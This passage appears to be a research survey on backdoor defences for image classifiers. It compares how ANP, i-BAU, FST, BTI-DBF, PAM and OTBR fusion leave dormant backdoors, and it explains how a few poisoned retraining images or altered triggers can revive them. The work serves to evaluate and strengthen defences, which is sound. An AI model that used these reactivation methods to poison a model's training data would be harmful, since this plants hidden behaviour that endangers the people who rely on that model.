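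7. **Reporting.** Publish every case, average within each dataset before averaging across datasets, and give confidence intervals for the differences between defences on the same networks.

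## Does a low attack success rate mean the backdoor is gone?

A repaired network can have an attack success rate (ASR) near zero and still retain much of what it learned about the trigger. When researchers briefly retrained repaired networks on data that included a few poisoned images, the ASR usually climbed back above 50% and often reached 100%. After the same retraining, networks that had never had a backdoor stayed below 10%. The published experiments on optimal-transport fusion (OTBR) don't include this test, and fused models might do badly on it because fusion, by design, keeps part of the backdoored model's weights.

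### Dormant and removed backdoors

ASR only measures how often the network predicts the target label when the trigger is present. Suppose a trigger adds 12 points to the "airplane" score in the backdoored network, and the correct label leads "airplane" by at least 5 points on nearly every image. A repair that cuts the trigger's effect to 4 points brings ASR close to zero, and so does one that removes the effect entirely. But the first repair leaves the backdoor dormant, with a third of the trigger's effect remaining, and a small change to the weights could reactivate it.

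*Rethinking Backdoor Adversarial Unlearning through the Lens of Catastrophic Forgetting* (Zhu, Wei and colleagues, 2026) sets a stricter standard: unlearning is complete if no backdoor effect remains and the network does about as well on clean images as one that was never poisoned. ASR alone can't show that no backdoor effect remains.

### The retuning test

Min, Qin and colleagues (2024), in *Uncovering, Explaining, and Mitigating the Superficial Safety of Backdoor Defense*, measured how quickly repaired networks relearn their backdoors. On CIFAR-10, they retrained each network for five epochs on 1,000 images, of which between one and ten were poisoned, depending on the attack. The rest were included to preserve clean accuracy. If a repair has removed the backdoor, the network should learn it no faster than a network that never had it.

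The number of poisoned images must be small because any network will learn a backdoor from enough of them. Min and colleagues used five for BadNets and found that ten would greatly raise even a clean network's ASR, making the test uninformative.

The experiments covered five defences. Three, ANP, i-BAU and FT-SAM, have appeared in earlier comparisons. The other two are FST, which resets the network's final layer and fine-tunes, and BTI-DBF, which reconstructs a likely trigger and trains the network to ignore it. The two controls were a never-poisoned network and a backdoored network repaired by fine-tuning on correctly labelled images containing the true trigger. A real defender could not carry out this repair.

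The table shows results for ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with 5% of the training images poisoned. Each cell gives the ASR before and then after retuning. LC is an attack that leaves the labels of poisoned images unchanged.

| Network | BadNets | Blended | SSBA | LC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never poisoned | 0.6, 0.2 | 0.9, 8.1 | 0.6, 1.3 | 0.8, 1.3 |
| Repaired with the true trigger | 0.9, 1.1 | 3.4, 4.9 | 0.5, 2.5 | 0.5, 0.4 |
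| ANP | 4.2, 100.0 | 0.3, 54.9 | 0.4, 82.7 | 0.9, 97.9 |
| i-BAU | 1.6, 100.0 | 5.8, 100.0 | 1.6, 94.0 | 2.5, 99.3 |
| FT-SAM | 2.1, 100.0 | 2.0, 78.9 | 4.8, 72.2 | 3.1, 97.9 |
| FST | 0.8, 100.0 | 0.8, 99.9 | 0.6, 85.5 | 0.4, 90.4 |
| BTI-DBF | 1.1, 100.0 | 0.0, 99.8 | 2.5, 68.6 | 2.6, 100.0 |

For Blended, a single poisoned image among the 1,000 brought back more than half of the attacks in every repaired network except the control.

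Min and colleagues report that ASR recovers by an average of about 82% for ANP and 85% for FST, meaning percentage points of ASR rather than shares of the ASR before repair. In their detailed CIFAR-10 results at 5% and 10% poisoning, ASR rises by an average of 81 points for ANP and 86 for FST.

Retuning didn't revive every backdoor. After i-BAU, it raised the ASR for BadNets to only 18% on ResNet-50, compared with 100% on ResNet-18, although the two networks had similar ASRs before retuning (1.2% and 1.6%). With 1% of the training images poisoned, the ASR of the network repaired with ANP stayed below 1% for Blended, lower than that of the never-poisoned control. Some repairs therefore remove the backdoor much more thoroughly than others, but the ASR before retuning doesn't show which ones do.

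The never-poisoned network is the better benchmark for removal because the other control learned to classify triggered images correctly, so it may have learned to resist the trigger as well as losing the backdoor. That control still shows that a repaired model can pass this test.

In 2026, Zhu, Wei and colleagues got similar results when they ran the test on models defended with BTI-DBF, ANP and SAU. ASR rose above 80% in most cases but stayed low in clean networks. *Rethinking Backdoor Repair Evaluation* (2026) also treats a backdoor's rapid recovery as a security concern, separate from whether ASR is low.

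### How far the repair moved the weights

To find out why one repair lasted and the others didn't, Min and colleagues measured ASR along the straight line between the backdoored model's weights and the repaired model's. Each point on this line is a plain fusion of the two models.

For the ordinary repairs, ASR had risen by more than 20 points once the original model supplied over half of the weights. For the network repaired with the true trigger, ASR was still 2% or less at that point and stayed low until the original supplied over 80%. Accuracy on clean images hardly changed along these paths, so it would not have revealed the difference.

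Min and colleagues conclude that ordinary repairs move a model's weights only just far enough for the attack to fail, so training on a few poisoned images is enough to move them back. Distance here means how much of the original backdoored model someone can mix back in before the attack works again. Two repairs could change the weights by the same total amount and differ greatly on this measure.

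The line analysis alone doesn't prove the explanation, because retuning doesn't have to follow the straight line back to the original. A better test is to push a repair further along that line and see whether the network relearns the backdoor more slowly.

### Path-Aware Minimization

That is roughly what Min and colleagues did with Path-Aware Minimization (PAM). PAM trains the network on clean images and on images carrying the trigger that BTI-DBF reconstructed, all with correct labels. At each step, it takes the current weights *W*, moves a distance ρ back towards the backdoored model, and calculates the gradient there:

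$$\tilde W=W+\rho\,\frac{W_0-W}{\|W_0-W\|},\qquad W\leftarrow W-\eta\,\nabla\mathcal{L}(\tilde W).$$

Here $W_0$ is the backdoored model's weights and η is the step size. The gradient comes from the interpolated model $\tilde W$, but the update applies to *W*.

In a simplified example, the trigger's effect is a single number, which is 12 in the backdoored model, and the attack fails below 5. Ordinary training might stop at 4, because the attack already fails there and the loss is already low. With ρ = 3, PAM calculates the gradient 3 higher, at 7, where the attack still works, so training continues until the effect is below 2.

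The results below are averages over the attacks, with 5% poisoning.

| Network and dataset | ACC: backdoored | ACC: after PAM | ASR: after PAM | ASR: after PAM and retuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | 94.6 | 92.7 | 2.2 | 4.6 |
| ResNet-50, CIFAR-10 | 94.1 | 92.4 | 1.2 | 5.0 |
| DenseNet-161, CIFAR-10 | 89.6 | 87.8 | 1.4 | 4.5 |
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-100 | 78.8 | 75.6 | 0.2 | 0.9 |
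| ResNet-18, Tiny ImageNet | 73.1 | 68.2 | 1.6 | 7.5 |

After retuning, PAM kept the attack success rate far lower than any of the five published defences. Min and colleagues say it lowers accuracy by around 2%, which is right for CIFAR-10, but in their results the loss was 3.3 points on CIFAR-100 and 4.9 on Tiny ImageNet.

Most of that accuracy loss doesn't seem to come from the extra push. BTI-DBF, which uses the same kind of reconstructed triggers without the push, ended within about 0.6 points of PAM's accuracy in all five settings. But BTI-DBF's networks relearned their backdoors, while PAM's mostly didn't. When BTI-DBF was combined with the training method behind FT-SAM, ASR still returned to at least 92% under all four attacks. This supports the idea that the direction of the push matters.

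Varying ρ gives further support. These figures are for Blended on CIFAR-10, where the backdoored network's accuracy was 94.8%.

| ρ | ACC after PAM | ASR after PAM | ASR after PAM and retuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 94.0 | 6.3 | 33.3 |
| 0.3 | 93.6 | 2.1 | 10.1 |
| 0.5 | 93.3 | 1.7 | 2.7 |
| 0.7 | 92.1 | 0.5 | 2.6 |
| 0.9 | 92.0 | 1.0 | 0.3 |

Raising ρ from 0.3 to 0.5 lowers the usual score, attack success rate (ASR), by only 0.4 points before retuning. After retuning, the difference is more than 7 points. Larger values of ρ made the repair more durable but lowered accuracy.

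For the main CIFAR-10 results, Min and colleagues used ρ = 0.5 against Blended and SSBA and ρ = 0.9 against BadNets and LC. A defender doesn't know which attack they face, so these results are somewhat optimistic. A defender with clean images could do what Min and colleagues suggest and choose ρ so that clean accuracy stays above a fixed limit, such as 92%.

PAM also depends on BTI-DBF reconstructing a reasonable trigger. Zhu, Wei and colleagues argue that this is a limitation against attacks whose triggers rely on the same features as ordinary classification. In their tests, BTI-DBF left an ASR of 83% under SIG, one such attack. Their own method, BI-BAU, searches for image changes that follow the backdoor's features but keep the picture's content, then trains the network to classify the changed images correctly. Its untargeted version had an average ASR of 1.4% over eight attacks on CIFAR-10.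 That version also lowered accuracy by 4.3 points on average, which they accept in order to remove backdoors that overlap with the clean task. They report that BI-BAU's ASR stays low after retuning.

### Looking for the backdoor inside the network

Retuning infers what remains from how the network behaves after more training. Zhu, Liang and Wu (2024), in *Breaking the False Sense of Security in Backdoor Defense through Re-Activation Attack*, instead compared the outputs of individual neurons. Their Backdoor Existence Coefficient (BEC) needs the backdoored model A, the repaired model D, a clean model C and a set of triggered images. It has three steps:

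1. In each layer of A, find the neurons whose outputs the trigger changes most. Record the outputs of the neurons in those positions in all three models.
2. Measure how similar D's outputs are to A's, and how similar C's are to A's. The measure, centred kernel alignment (CKA), compares how the outputs vary from image to image and equals 1 for identical outputs.
3. Rescale the result so that the clean model scores 0 and the backdoored model scores 1, then average over the *N* layers:

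$$\text{BEC}=\frac1N\sum_{l=1}^{N}\frac{S^{(l)}_{D,A}-S^{(l)}_{C,A}}{S^{(l)}_{A,A}-S^{(l)}_{C,A}}.$$

Here $S^{(l)}_{D,A}$ is the similarity between D and A in layer *l*. If it is 0.8 in a layer where the clean model's similarity to A is 0.3, that layer contributes (0.8 − 0.3)/(1 − 0.3), about 0.71.

Zhu, Liang and Wu found high coefficients in networks whose ASR was close to zero. They show the values only in plots, but describe FST's as notably high and those of SAU, FT-SAM and i-BAU as relatively low. These defences rank differently by ASR. FST left an average ASR of 2.4%, about the same as SAU's 2.1% and lower than i-BAU's 6.8%.

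BEC and retuning results don't fully match either. i-BAU has a relatively low BEC, but it had the highest average ASR of the five defences in the retuning table. The two studies used different networks and mostly different attacks, so these results don't directly contradict each other, but a low BEC isn't enough to show that a backdoor won't return.

BEC may also overstate how much of a backdoor remains. The repaired model is derived from the backdoored one, while the clean model was trained separately. Even after a perfect repair, the repaired model's neurons would probably resemble the backdoored model's more than the clean model's neurons do, so part of the coefficient may reflect this shared origin. A fairer comparison would include a network repaired with the true trigger, which has the same origin but resists retuning.

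Attackers can sometimes revive a dormant backdoor by altering the trigger, without changing the repaired network. But altered triggers also fool networks that never had a backdoor, so a successful attack doesn't by itself show that a backdoor remains. When the attacker knew the network's weights, Zhu, Liang and Wu measured an average attack success rate of 79% on repaired networks and 62% on clean ones, across four combinations of network and dataset. When the attacker didn't know the weights, the averages were 53% and 41%.

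The invertible pruning masks described earlier are also vulnerable to altered triggers. In ten tests on traffic signs, Dunnett and colleagues found that these triggers succeeded between 19% and 98% of the time. The average was 60%, about the same as for FT-SAM (61%) but well above SAU's 40%. Dunnett and colleagues don't list a never-poisoned network for comparison, so it is unclear how much of this success comes from leftover backdoors.

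### Fusion stays close on purpose

PAM makes a repair last by moving the network away from the backdoored original, whereas fusion moves it back to recover accuracy. Subtracting the original weights from OTBR's final formula shows by how much:

$$\theta^*-\theta_{bd}=\lambda\,(\tilde\theta_{pn}-\theta_{bd}).$$

At the default λ of 0.5, fusion averages the original model's weights equally with the pruned and transported weights, which undoes half of the change that pruning and transport made.

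Fused models may therefore relearn their backdoors quickly, though this is an inference, because Lin and colleagues report no retuning test for OTBR. Networks pruned with ANP usually relearned the attack within five epochs, even though ANP restores nothing after pruning. OTBR restores the pruned neurons' weights to about half their original values, so retraining would only need to roughly double them.

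A second clue is that Lin and colleagues recommend a λ of at least 0.4. Accuracy improves as λ falls, so they presumably set this limit because ASR became too high in their BadNets tests. The transported weights don't depend on λ, so lowering it moves the fused model in a straight line towards the original, as in the analysis by Min and colleagues. Going from 0.5 to 0.4 covers only a fifth of the distance back. If the attack returns soon after that, OTBR has a smaller safety margin than some of the repairs that failed the retuning test.

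Keeping half of the original's weights does not always lead to a high ASR, though. The network repaired with the true trigger had an ASR of 2% or less when mixed equally with the backdoored model. The result depends on how thoroughly the fusion partner has lost the backdoor, and OTBR has only random noise to guide its pruning. Transport also changes the connections between layers, which might make the old backdoor harder to rebuild.

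For some plainly fused models, recalculating the batch-normalisation statistics on clean images might be enough to recover the attack, without any poisoned images. BEC would be useful for detecting this kind of dormant backdoor because it uses CKA, which ignores overall scale. If fusion halved the outputs of all the backdoor neurons in a layer, ASR might fall to zero, but the layer would still count as fully backdoored under BEC.

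TSC might hold up better because it first moves far from the original model. But it then moves partway back to regain accuracy, so a similar trade-off applies. Its success against attacks designed to survive fine-tuning doesn't show that the backdoor stays removed if someone later retrains the network on poisoned data.

This would be easy to test. Someone with the trigger could retune the pruned copy, plain fusions and OTBR models at several values of λ, and a never-poisoned network on the same few poisoned images. Plotting accuracy against ASR after retuning would show how much of the accuracy that fusion recovers is gained by making the repair less durable.

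### When a dormant backdoor matters

Min and colleagues say that changing a repaired model's weights is impractical for a real attacker, and they use retuning mainly as a measurement. If a company repairs a classifier, runs it on its own servers and never updates it, retuning is not a threat. The remaining risk comes from altered triggers, which require access only to the network's inputs, although a network that was never poisoned would also be exposed to some of that risk.

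The reply is much weaker if the network will be trained again. Many people download a model to fine-tune it, and a company may keep updating its classifier with pictures from users. An attacker can then bring the backdoor back without access to the weights by getting a few poisoned images into the new data. In the CIFAR-10 tests, between one and ten poisoned images in 1,000 were enough for most repaired networks, while the same images had little effect on a network that had never been poisoned. A company that plans such updates should therefore look for evidence from a retuning test before relying on a repair, and it should check new training images for poisoning even if the repaired network's ASR was zero.
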